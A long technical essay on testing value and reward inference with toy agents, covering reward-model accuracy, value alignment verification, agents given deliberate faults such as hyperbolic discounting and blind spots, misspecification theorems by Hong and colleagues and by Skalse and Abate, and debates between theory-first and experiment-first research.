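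The same problem arises in recent work on language models. Developers train a *reward model* to score a language model's answers, then train the language model to get high scores. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), they mostly judge reward models by accuracy, which is how often the model ranks two answers in the same order as the true reward does. Accuracy may mislead if the test answers differ from those the language model produces during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark whose accuracy scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. When reward models were used for training, results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same lineage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on this benchmark correlated negatively with how much the trained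 language models improved. The "true" reward in those experiments was itself a reward model, so they show that the two measures can disagree, but not which is closer to what people want.

### A driving test for values

Sometimes the tester needs only a pass or a fail. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest set of questions needed to check whether a robot shares a person's values. The robot passes with tolerance ε if its regret is at most ε from every starting state, where regret is how far its policy falls short of the best possible policy, measured by the person's utility. The same standard can test value inference if the tester replaces the person's utility with the known utility, and the robot with a planner that acts on the inferred one.

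For an exact pass, every policy that is best under the robot's inferred utility function must also be best under the person's true one. A function that is zero everywhere fails because every policy is best under it, including policies that are not best under the person's.

Brown and colleagues assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. In one of their small worlds, the person gives 50 points to a green square, −1 to white squares and −50 to blue ones. A tester can verify any rational robot there by asking only whether it would rather go to the green square than visit more white ones, and whether it prefers white squares to blue. A tester who can only watch actions can never be certain of an exact match. In a driving simulation with an artificial person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot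 study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

They also proved that two questions can cover every world with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and their results differ. This seems to answer Hong and colleagues' worry about unknown worlds, but only if the tester can build any world she likes and see the robot's whole policy in it, and the robot always acts optimally. A planner in a toy test can meet these conditions, but a person can't.

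### Matching the score to the claim

A method can be guaranteed to succeed on one score and bound to fail on another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn a task. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, they can do nearly as well as the learner by always predicting that her latest action is the best one. But no method can guarantee accurate values for the other actions, because a learner who has settled on the best action need not reveal how much worse the rest are. If she instead settles into Boltzmann choices, the observer can infer this from her mistakes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a simple method recovers the values once the tester fixes their sum. It would therefore be unfair to fail a method for numerical error in the first case,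 but judging it only on the best action would be too generous in the second.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore give each use of an inferred reward its own loss. For imitation, the loss is the difference in true utility between the imitator and the original agent. For planning in a new world, it is regret in that world. When several reward functions fit the record, they recommend the one with the smallest worst-case loss, which may not itself fit the record. The commuter's hundred mornings, for example, gave a c of 4.8 or 15.9, depending on which of two values of β the observer assumed. If those are the only possibilities, the safest estimate is 10.35, because it is off by at most 5.55 minutes, although neither β would produce it.

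For the claims that a theory of value inference makes, the following scores fit best.

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The behaviour fits only one utility function | The largest STARC distance between any two functions that fit equally well |
| The answer narrows as the agent improves | The same distance, for a series of increasingly capable agents |
| A small fault in the agent causes a small error | STARC distance from the known utility, and regret in changed worlds chosen beforehand |
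| The method can copy the agent | The difference in true utility between copy and agent, in the original world |
| A helper can use the inferred utility | True utility gained, compared with an agent that never slips |
| Odd cases get sensible verdicts | Agreement with verdicts written down beforehand, since there is no true function to measure from |

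## Giving the toy agent realistic faults

In the worked example with coloured options, the agent that wanted red made random mistakes, and Kosoy's rule still worked once the record was long enough. But people's mistakes tend to repeat. Suppose an agent wants red but never looks at the option on the far right, which is the red one in a quarter of its choices. The tester adds "prefers red except on the far right" to the list of candidates, at 9 bits compared with 3 for "prefers red". After eight choices, including two misses, "prefers red" still leads by nearly 4 to 1. After sixteen choices and four misses, the new candidate leads by 10 to 1. The observer would now mistake the agent's oversight for a preference, and a longer record would make the error worse.

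Testers will never see this happen if their agent acts exactly as the inference assumes. Such a test is almost certain to succeed if the code works and there is enough data. Several researchers have therefore given their agents faults on purpose, and they disagree about how much damage a small fault can do.

### False beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled agents that walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. An agent can be wrong about which places are open, and it can discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that its preferences will change as it gets closer to a temptation, while a *sophisticated* agent foresees the change and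 plans around it.

Suppose, for example, that k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6, a café meal is worth 10, and the café is two steps beyond the doughnut shop. Four steps before the shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 6/5 = 1.2 and the meal's is 10/7 = 1.43, so the naive agent sets off for the café. One step before the shop, the doughnut's value is 3 and the meal's is 2.5, so the agent stops for a doughnut. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and take a longer route that avoids the shop.

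An observer who knows how the agent discounts can infer from the lapse that the meal is worth between 8.4 and 12. The agent wouldn't have set off for the café if the meal were worth less, or stopped if it were worth more. Using their method, Evans and colleagues similarly inferred from a path like this one that either the agent's choices were very noisy, or the agent was naive and valued the café more than the doughnuts, though not by too much.

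In Evans and colleagues' most demanding case, the agent ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by a roundabout route. An observer who ignores time inconsistency concludes that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The researchers' method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café.

They judged the method by comparing its inferences with people's, not with a utility function they had set themselves. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% thought that the agent preferred the café. The paper gives a margin of plus or minus 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. (If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual 95% margin would be nearer 14 points.) In another experiment, 120 people who knew that the agent had accurate beliefs rated several explanations of its path. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the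 agent yielded to temptation or avoided it. A further 71 people, who weren't told what the agent knew, wrote their own explanations. They mostly mentioned a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open. The method's three highest-scoring explanations were the same as theirs.

This is decent evidence that the method reasons about the agent roughly as people do, but people could be wrong about the agent too. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority. Their method had both faults built in, so the experiments don't show what happens when the agent has a fault that nobody thought of.

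### Learning the fault from the data

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem shows that an observer who doesn't know the agent's fault can't learn it without assuming something else. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. One was that the observer already knows the agent's reward function in some tasks, and the other was that the agent is close to optimal. In both cases they also assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks.

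The experiments used random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The six simulated agents were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one that looked only a few steps ahead, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated this. Each agent had a noisy version that chose its moves from a Boltzmann distribution. The observer's planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Once the network had learned to imitate an agent, the method adjusted the reward function until the network's policy matched the one observed.

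With known rewards, the network trained on 7,000 of the agent's policies, and the method then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. Without known rewards, it trained first on 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent, and then learned the planner and the rewards together from 8,000 of the faulty agent's policies. The score was the true reward that an optimal planner would collect using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows the paper's results averaged over the six agents in each group.

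| What the observer does | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimality, with an exact planner | 96% | 48% |
| Assumes optimality, with a neural planner | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choices, with a neural planner | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
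| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% | 3% |

When the planner was a neural network in both cases, learning the fault did better overall than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. For an optimal agent, the exact planner scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored in the high eighties.

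That conclusion fits the agents without noise but not the others. The exact planner scored 96% or more for both kinds of hyperbolic discounter, although it wrongly assumed that they were optimal. For the agent whose only fault was Boltzmann noise, it scored 8.7%. Randomness therefore harmed the inference here far more than the biases that psychologists write about. The scoring method may partly explain the high scores for the discounters. Shah and colleagues suspect that an observer who finds only the best square will score well, since a planner can go there and stay. A hyperbolic discounter that eventually reaches the best square still shows the observer where it is.

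The last row of the table shows why the observer needs to assume near-optimality. Without that assumption, the observer runs into Mindermann and Armstrong's flipped-sign problem. This method was useless for recovering rewards, yet it predicted behaviour best. When the experimenters moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, against 60% to 64% for the other methods with neural planners. The exact planner, which had recovered the rewards almost perfectly, predicted only 26%. Ties between equally good moves make high accuracy difficult, but a tester who judged the methods by their predictions would have ranked the worst method above the best.

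### Faults that help the observer

The naive agent's stop for a doughnut narrowed down what the café was worth to it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives another example of a fault revealing what an agent values. Two rewards lie near a hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger reward.

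As an invented example, suppose the rewards are 1 and 4, either path carries a 50% risk of falling in, and the penalty for falling is 10. Going for the larger reward has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so a rational agent stays away. An optimist who puts the risk at 10% expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 and goes. If the rewards swapped places, she would take the other path.

The optimism helps the observer only if the observer knows about it. If the observer takes the optimist for a rational agent, her choice will seem to show that the reward is worth at least 10. The same fault can therefore improve the inference or spoil it, so a tester should run each faulty agent twice, once with an observer who knows about the fault and once with one who doesn't.

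### A tiny fault that ruins the answer

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so Hong and colleagues asked whether a nearly correct one is good enough. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the agent's action to the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities agree.

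The paper begins with a theorem that, when actions lie on a continuous scale, a tiny error in the assumed model of the agent can make the inferred reward parameters badly wrong. For any record of behaviour, any assumed model and any margin of error, however small, there is an agent that stays within that margin of the model in every situation and for which the recorded actions are the most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

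Their example amounts to someone setting a dial between 0 and 1, where a number θ fixes whether she likes low settings (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The observer assumes she makes Boltzmann choices, and she does, except that if she likes low settings, she is also extremely attracted to a very narrow strip at the top of the dial. The strip is so narrow that she almost never lands on it, so her policy is nearly the same as the one the observer assumes. But if the observer sees only one setting, and it is at the very top, the observer will infer that θ is about 1 when it is really about 0.

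Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the fault has to affect exactly the recorded actions, and the record isn't typical of what she does. The proof also requires continuous actions, so it doesn't apply to an agent with four coloured options.

### When the error stays in proportion

Their more hopeful theorem assumes that both the agent's policy and the assumed model are *strongly log-concave*. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount m. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/m times the average divergence between the model and the agent.

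Roughly, the condition is that an action which becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't become attractive again at higher values. Hong and colleagues think that most natural behaviour meets this condition, but they give a simple exception. In a three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when the parameter is from 0 to 4 or from 6 to 10, but not between 4 and 6.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee may be too weak to use. Suppose the commuter's β is 0.5 and her c, the minutes she would give up to avoid a change, can be anywhere from 0 to 20. The curve bends by 0.037 at c = 5 but by only 0.00003 at c = 20, where she almost always goes direct and a slightly different c would barely affect her choices. The theorem must use the smaller figure, so 2/m is about 65,000. If the model predicts that she goes direct on 82% of mornings when she really does so on 77%, the divergence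 is about 0.007, and the theorem allows an error of more than 20 minutes, which is more than the whole range of c. The actual error would be about 0.6 minutes.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the size of the bound. In three small gridworlds, the agent could head for a goal worth 3 or a nearer square worth 1, avoiding lava on the way. Its moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer knew the whole reward function except the goal's value. Some agents underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others undervalued future rewards. Hong and colleagues increased each fault gradually and found that small divergences always came with small errors in the inferred value.

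They repeated the test in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, with the pad's position as the unknown. Agents that misjudged their engines' power produced the same pattern, as did agents that hadn't finished learning to fly.

Finally, ten people played a version with simplified controls. They tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. The observer's model mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the share of the human policy rose.

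This is a rare case where the faults are human and the right answer is known, since the players were meant to land on the pad. But the observer had to infer only one number. The "better" models were also better by construction, because each contained more of the policy that generated the data. Someone who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure that it will improve the model in the same way.

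### When a slightly wrong model gives no guarantee

Skalse and Abate reach a much gloomier verdict, and start from a precise definition of robustness. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the rule by which the agent really acts. Both turn a reward function into a policy. Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

- if f turns one reward function into the same policy that g produces from another, the two functions are at most ε apart;
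- if f turns two reward functions into the same policy, those two are also at most ε apart;
- f can produce every policy that g can produce;
- f and g are not the same.

The first condition matters most. It limits how far the inferred function can be from the true one, because the observer sees a policy that g produced from the true function and looks for a function from which f would produce the same policy. The second excludes cases where f has a blind spot that g happens to avoid. The third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under the model.

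*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) had first used a stricter version, which counts an inferred reward function as wrong unless it is equivalent to the true one. The optimality model tolerated no misspecification. Boltzmann rationality did much better if the observer only needs to know which policies are best. It identifies those correctly for any agent that sometimes tries every action and takes the best ones most often. A false belief can break this condition, as when the commuter who underrates the connection usually takes the direct train although the other route is better for her. If the observer needs the ranking of all policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and maximum causal entropy only a wrong α.

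Assuming a β of 0.1 instead of 0.5 put the simulated commuter's c at 17 instead of 5, but this mistake is harmless in her own world. The direct train is better for her under either value of c, so both reward functions rank her policies in the same way there. The STARC distance between them is therefore zero in that world, though the mistake matters once her options change.

In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate found that the guarantee fails for all three standard models if the discount factor, or the account of how actions lead to results, is wrong. They supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct answer, but left the question for later. In 2024, using STARC as the distance, they found that this is not guaranteed.

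Suppose an agent can travel from a start to an end directly or through a middle state. Its discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. Any reward function that fits the agent's behaviour can be changed by adding 910 for entering the middle state and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.91 this is potential shaping, so the new function fits equally well. At 0.90 the later loss counts for only 900, so each visit to the middle state gains 10. Scaling up both numbers makes the gain as large as we like. The observer has no way to choose between the two functions, even though different routes may be best for the agent under each. If the tester scores with the observer's discount factor instead, the same trick works on the agent's true function. Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't help, because larger numbers can produce the same gain.

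Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in every world where actions make a difference. Any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the STARC distance will be below 0.5, which is the distance between an ordinary reward function and complete indifference.

The result for wrong dynamics is similar. On a grid, an agent might slip, so that a move to the right takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, and the other moves slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of those three outcomes. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions give the opposite values on the left and 0 for going straight up or down, the slipping agent will behave identically under the two. But if an observer wrongly believes that the agent never slips, the first function will seem to reward going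 right and the second going left.

They also show that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function. If the commuter goes direct on 50.5% of mornings, she slightly prefers the direct train, but if she does so on 49.5%, she slightly prefers to change. The policies are almost the same, but the preferences are opposite, and the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1. No continuous behavioural model, which includes the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, can guarantee a distance below 1 after even a tiny change in the policy. Requiring large reward functions doesn't solve this, because it doesn't exclude people who are nearly indifferent. Two functions can share a large part that has no effect on behaviour and differ only in their tiny, opposite preferences.

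### Why the two verdicts differ

Both verdicts can be correct about the same fault. Suppose an agent chooses between a snack worth 1 now and a meal worth 3 in two steps. It discounts by a factor of 0.90 per step, so the meal is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 to it now. An observer who knows everything except the value of the meal, and assumes a discount factor of 0.91, will put that value at 2.43/0.828 = 2.93, a tiny error, as Hong and colleagues would expect. An observer who must infer the reward for every step could also return the reward function with 910 added and 1,000 subtracted, as Skalse and Abate warn.

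The theorems don't contradict each other, because they apply to different problems. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the record best, as strong log-concavity implies, and they set aside identifiability. Potential shaping changes the reward function without changing the probability of any action, so the curve is flat in that direction, m is zero, and the theorem gives no limit on the error. Skalse and Abate consider reward functions that differ in this way. They object that a unique best fit is rare in real problems, and that Hong and colleagues never establish whether log-concavity usually holds.

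It also matters how the distance between preferences is measured. The preferences behind the commuter's 50.5% and 49.5% are almost identical by Hong and colleagues' squared difference but as far apart as possible by STARC, even though mistaking one for the other would add almost no time to her commute.

Finally, Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible true function, so a single bad pair refutes it. They acknowledge that the inferred function could still be close to the truth in most cases. Their counterexample for the discount factor involves someone who gains 910 by reaching a place and loses 1,000 by leaving it. Few people have tastes like that, so an observer could rule such functions out in advance. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate note that the problem with the discount factor disappears if only one step in the whole world carries a reward. But an observer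 who rules functions out needs to be sure that the true one is among those that remain, which is difficult for human values.

The encouraging results come mostly from problems with one unknown number, and the discouraging ones from reward functions that hardly anyone would have. Most of what people would want to infer lies between these. Skalse and Abate make the stronger case for anyone who wants a guarantee before relying on inferred values, but their theorems don't show how often an ordinary fault causes a large error, which a toy test can measure.

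In more recent work, the answer again depends on what the observer can assume. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed this in 2026 for agents that are still learning, a case Hong and colleagues had tested only by experiment. In 2025, Lazzati and Metelli accepted that several functions will fit and proposed limiting the harm by choosing the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

### Choosing the faults

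A tester can give the simulated commuter or the agent that prefers red most of the faults in these studies.

| Fault | How to build it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | Make the agent more or less reliable than the observer assumes | The right ranking in the original world, but bad advice when the options change |
| Wrong discount factor | Make the agent care slightly less about later steps | A small error with one unknown, and possibly a large one when every step can carry a reward |
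| False belief | Make the commuter think that the connection fails every other morning | A dislike of changing trains that she doesn't have |
| Temptation | Make nearby rewards loom large, as with the doughnuts | Lapses that the observer takes for noise or for a real preference |
| Blind spot | Hide the option on the far right from the agent | An oversight that looks like a taste, more so as the record grows |

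Shah and colleagues' results are a good reason to run each fault both with and without random slips. Hyperbolic discounting alone barely lowered the exact planner's score, but discounting with Boltzmann noise roughly halved it. The tester should also check that the fault changes what the agent does. If the agent makes the same choices with and without the fault, a good score is not evidence of robustness.

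The tester should try each fault at several sizes, starting with very small ones, and plot the error against the size of the fault, as Hong and colleagues did. She should then repeat the tests with more unknowns, because a method that recovers the value of one goal may fail when it has to infer a reward for every square. The experiments with encouraging results didn't cover that case.

The tester also shouldn't choose only faults that the method already allows for. If the method includes hyperbolic discounting, a hyperbolic agent tests only whether the method can recognise that fault. A colleague who hasn't seen the method could supply one or two more faults.

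In a small world, a computer can also search for worst cases directly. For each faulty agent, it can search for the reward function that is farthest from the true one but fits the record as well as the method's answer does. It can also try many small changes to the policy and keep the one that does the most damage. The tester should report these worst cases separately from the average over faults chosen in advance. If the average is good but the worst case is terrible, she should check whether anyone could plausibly have the reward functions behind the worst case.

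## What a toy result supports and what it does not

The tester now has error figures for a dozen or so agents she wrote herself, and she wants to know what she can infer from them about agents she didn't write. Failures are easier to interpret than successes, because one failure can refute a general claim, but a theory can succeed on any number of agents and still fail on the next.

### What a failure refutes

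In *Finding Goals in the World Model*, the SERI MATS team argued that a rule like Kosoy's should converge on a person's utility function even if the person is irrational in many ways. An observer can account for a lapse either by rating the person as slightly less competent or by writing an exception into the utility function, which makes it longer. The team expected the rule to penalise the exceptions more, and so to favour the utility function without them.

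The agent with a blind spot on the far right is a counterexample. After sixteen choices, the rule favoured "prefers red except on the far right" over "prefers red" by 10 to 1. The agent is competent, since only about one random policy in 26,000 picks red as often as it does. Its true utility function takes 3 bits to state. Giving competence less weight would only postpone the error, because the gap in competence between the two candidates grows by nearly 3 bits with every four choices, while the difference in length stays at 6 bits.

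A defender of the claim could better reply by changing ξ, the distribution that supplies the random policies. The calculation above draws them uniformly. If ξ gives simple policies more weight, "always choose red" comes up fairly often, and it does at least as well as the agent by either utility function. Neither function can then score many bits of competence, so the shorter one correctly comes out ahead. But "prefers red" then never gets more than a few bits ahead of "indifferent", however long the record is. So the toy refutes the claim for uniform draws. The team's argument did not specify ξ, and anyone defending it now has to choose one.

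A theory's failure on an agent that breaks its assumptions doesn't refute the theory. When Kosoy's rule infers the wrong values for the control agent that always picks what it wants least, the result shows only that the rule's claim doesn't cover such an agent.

### What a success shows

Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, tested an idea close to value inference. A program that learns to pursue its own goal among people may have to learn what those people want, and researchers could then extract this from its neural network. In Wichers's small grid world, the program earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. The program can scare the human off with an electric fence, but the fence reduces its reward at every step, so it does best to wait until the human is about to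 lose patience.

Wichers then used 50 labelled examples to train a classifier to judge whether the human was content from the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally). The score, AUC, is the chance that the classifier rates a random contented moment above a random discontented one, so guessing gets 0.5. The classifier scored 0.93, against 0.80 for one that saw only the picture of the grid. A classifier that used a single activation scored 0.88. Wichers also trained programs in a version where they lost nothing when the human took apples. A classifier using their activations scored only 0.79, about the same as the one that saw only the picture. This is a good control because it suggests that the gain came from the program having to track the human's mood.

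The experiment shows that a program can learn human preferences without being told to, and that the idea is definite enough to measure. It is also decent evidence that the code works. Wichers also presents it as evidence that real-world programs will learn human preferences. It offers little support for that, because Wichers designed the grid so that the best strategy depends on noticing when the human is about to get angry. The main question is whether real tasks share this feature, which the experiment does not test.

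*Understanding (With) Toy Models*, a philosophy of science paper by Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), separates toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that don't. A model with only the sun and one planet belongs to Newton's mechanics. An astronomer can work out how wrong it is, because Newton's theory also gives the pull of the planets it leaves out. Even at its nearest, Jupiter pulls on the earth about 18,000 times less strongly than the sun does. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation doesn't belong to such a theory. Agents of two colours live on a grid, and each one moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. The grid soon divides into separate blocks, although the agents would rather live in a mixed city. The model explains how a city could become segregated without strong prejudice, but it doesn't show that this happened in a real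 city such as Chicago.

Most toy tests of value inference are like Schelling's model. No well-confirmed theory of human choice gives the size of the error caused by leaving out a habit or a false belief, and the theorems on misspecification support opposite conclusions depending on how much the observer already knows. Kosoy's programme can be seen as an attempt to supply the missing theory.

### The same idea in Doom

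Wichers, Volpato and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction of human preferences*, tried the method again in VizDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom for AI research. The program could move left or right and fire. A monster stood in for the human, and its "preference" was whether it was attacking the program or an infected marine. The team trained on 50 labelled examples, checked on 500 and averaged the results over ten rounds. In the grid world, starting from the program's network had again beaten a classifier trained on the picture. In Doom, none of the techniques that used the program's network did better than a classifier trained on the picture. The team had also begun to set up the strategy game StarCraft II, but training there was expensive and unstable, and they dropped the project after the Doom result.

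This counts against the claim that any program trained near a human will store the human's preferences in a form that reduces the need for labelled examples. A gain as large as the 0.13 in the first grid world would have been hard to miss. With 500 examples split evenly between the two answers, chance moves an AUC of 0.8 by only about 0.02 in a round, though the random choice of 50 training examples adds to that variation.

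This result doesn't rule out the narrower claim that a program learns about the human when its own reward depends on doing so. Testing that in Doom would mean repeating Wichers's control with two programs, one that loses reward if it ignores whom the monster is attacking and one that doesn't. A commenter suggested that some preferences may be too easy to read from the picture and others too hard for the program to learn, so that only those in between can show a difference. Mislav Jurić, a member of the team, agreed and said they had mostly chosen the preferences by intuition. If both classifiers score close to 1, the preference was too easy, and if both score close to 0.5, probably neither had learned it.

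The project shows that a clear success in one toy environment did not predict the result in Doom, which is only somewhat richer and still far simpler than a street full of people.

### Steps the toy takes for granted

Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, has also proposed a procedure for combining someone's contradictory preferences into one utility function. *Full toy model for preference learning* (Armstrong, 2019) applies it to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt into bins. Armstrong deliberately gave the robot messy preferences. It answers the same question with different strength depending on the wording, and it has weak preferences between floor tiles.

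Before the procedure can combine anything, it has to group the questions that mean the same thing and drop the differences that don't matter. Armstrong relies on machine learning for this, and says he is assuming it will label the right differences as noise. He had wanted to use a real trained agent, but couldn't find one transparent enough.

A lot depends on that assumption. Suppose one tile is next to a heater that slowly cooks the eggs, so the robot slightly prefers the other tiles. Suppose it also answers a little more strongly whenever a question mentions the bins first. Both effects are small and steady. An algorithm that drops small differences will lose both, and one that keeps consistent differences will keep both. To keep only the heater effect, an algorithm needs the normative assumption that the order of words in a question isn't something to care about. Mindermann and Armstrong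 say observation can't supply assumptions of this kind. A tester could build this robot and see which difference the algorithm throws away.

Working through the example exposed a flaw in the procedure. The robot dislikes a blegg moving to the right along the belt, but it has no preference between bleggs on the belt and bleggs anywhere else. The procedure can't compare the two groups, so it gives them the same average value. If the belt has four squares and each step to the right lowers a blegg's value by 1 (an invented figure), the squares get values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 from left to right. A blegg at the left end of the belt is then worth more than one on the floor, which Armstrong admits is odd. He later gives the robot the opinion that only the bins should matter, which removes the belt values. A real person might have no such opinion, in which case the odd values would remain.

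Then purple cubes and eggs start to arrive. The robot could ignore them, count a purple cube as partly a rube, or sort purple things into bins of their own. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how machine learning extends concepts, on the designers' defaults, or on the robot's own views about its preferences. All three options give the same result for every red cube and blue egg, so no test with only those objects could distinguish between them.

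Kosoy's rule has a similar problem with description lengths. In the worked example, the tester set the lengths herself and could see that 3 extra bits changed the winner, but nobody can state the length of a person's utility function to within 3 bits. The SERI MATS team planned to write utility functions in terms of a neural network's internal states, and worried that strange goals might have short descriptions in those terms. A toy test whose candidates are written in plain English won't show whether that happens.

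The amount of computation also grows with the size of the problem. A computer can check all 256 policies in the worked example, but a ten-by-ten grid with four moves from each square has about 10⁶⁰. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy notes that known methods can learn to act nearly optimally in reasonable time if the world has few states and no irreversible mistakes, but that such worlds are too simple to describe the real one. Once irreversible mistakes such as walking off a cliff are possible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

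In a toy test, the tester also gives the method the agent's policy, whereas in a trained network somebody has to find the agent first. One member of the SERI MATS team came to see this as the key difficulty in their approach, because the competence score requires identifying a person inside the network's model of the world and replacing that person's policy with others for comparison.

### Theorems first or tests first

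Kosoy would put most of the extra effort into theorems. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she told Petillo her main reason, which is that nobody can safely extend a measured trend without a theory behind it. Behaviour may change abruptly somewhere beyond the measurements, and she compares this to looking one step ahead when the cliff is three steps away. The worked example had a smaller abrupt change somewhere between eight choices and 36, and a few lines of algebra explain it without any experiment. Kosoy also points out that algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them without waiting for data, as the reader who refuted her conjecture about AIXI did.

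She accepts that a proof still leaves doubt about its assumptions, and compares it to a provably secure protocol whose user chooses their own birthday as the password. Someone would still have to measure whether people are as good at getting what they want as the theory assumes. She told Petillo that she wants both theory and experiment, that theory has fallen behind, and that she hopes to set up an experimental group to work closely with her. She also thinks that if researchers can prove a toy algorithm is safe, they may be able to design a practical one by analogy, much as deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks, resembles an older method that mathematicians understand.

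She advised the SERI MATS team to avoid practical implementations, meaning ones that could compete with neural networks, until the theory is much further along, because of the risks. Her theory describes agents that build good models of the world and plan with them, so the worry is presumably that a working version could be a powerful agent before anyone knew how to give it the right goals. A program that picks coloured options is far less capable than that, so her advice is not an objection to toy tests.

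Kosoy's argument implies that experiments would deserve more weight if researchers could repeatedly predict the behaviour of much larger or differently built systems without relying on a theory. She told Petillo that she expected it to be several decades before AI poses an existential risk. If there is much less time than that, the case for waiting for theorems is weaker.

The best argument for experiments is what the SERI MATS team still didn't know when it finished. The team didn't know which prior over utility functions to use, how to recognise a good one, or how long a stretch of history a utility function should score. It also worried that a search for competent agents might find chess programs and thermometers before the person. Researchers have to make these choices before they can run a program, though they can prove theorems for years without making them. Experiments also reveal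 problems that are hard to foresee on paper. For agents without random noise, Shah and colleagues found that replacing an exact planner with a neural network did more harm than assuming the wrong bias. Some definitions may already be suitable for the tests on neural networks that one team member wanted. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that its method could scale up with deep networks, because it can work with utility functions that a computer improves in small steps.

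This argument assumes that small tests are a guide to larger ones, and the Doom project is a reason for caution. A fair test of the assumption would be to predict from the toy results, before training a set of networks, which methods will best recover each network's reward. If those predictions were no better than guesses, toy tests would be a poor way to choose between methods, though they would still find bugs and bad definitions. They might still be worth running. Fischer (2025) argues in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that whether to pursue an experiment depends on what it could teach, how likely it is to succeed and how feasible it is. A test with coloured options does well on the last two criteria, unlike one in StarCraft.

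Kosoy thinks theorists should tell experimenters which experiments would be most interesting, but there is some evidence against leaving the choice entirely to theorists. Dubova and colleagues (2021) simulated scientists who chose experiments in different ways, and those who chose at random ended up with the best theories. Those who tried to confirm or refute a theory kept to a simpler part of their world, and their theories seemed more successful than they were. This is also a toy result, so it shows that choosing experiments by theory can lead to worse theories, but not how often it does. A tester can guard against this with little effort by drawing some of her agents at random from a large class of programs.

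### Christiano's objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that success in simple settings will carry over to hard cases, though he favours building rich toy models. He accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people act nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

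Christiano isolates the difficulty by removing the practical obstacles. He supposes that the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find some reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open. He thinks it would still be very tough if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

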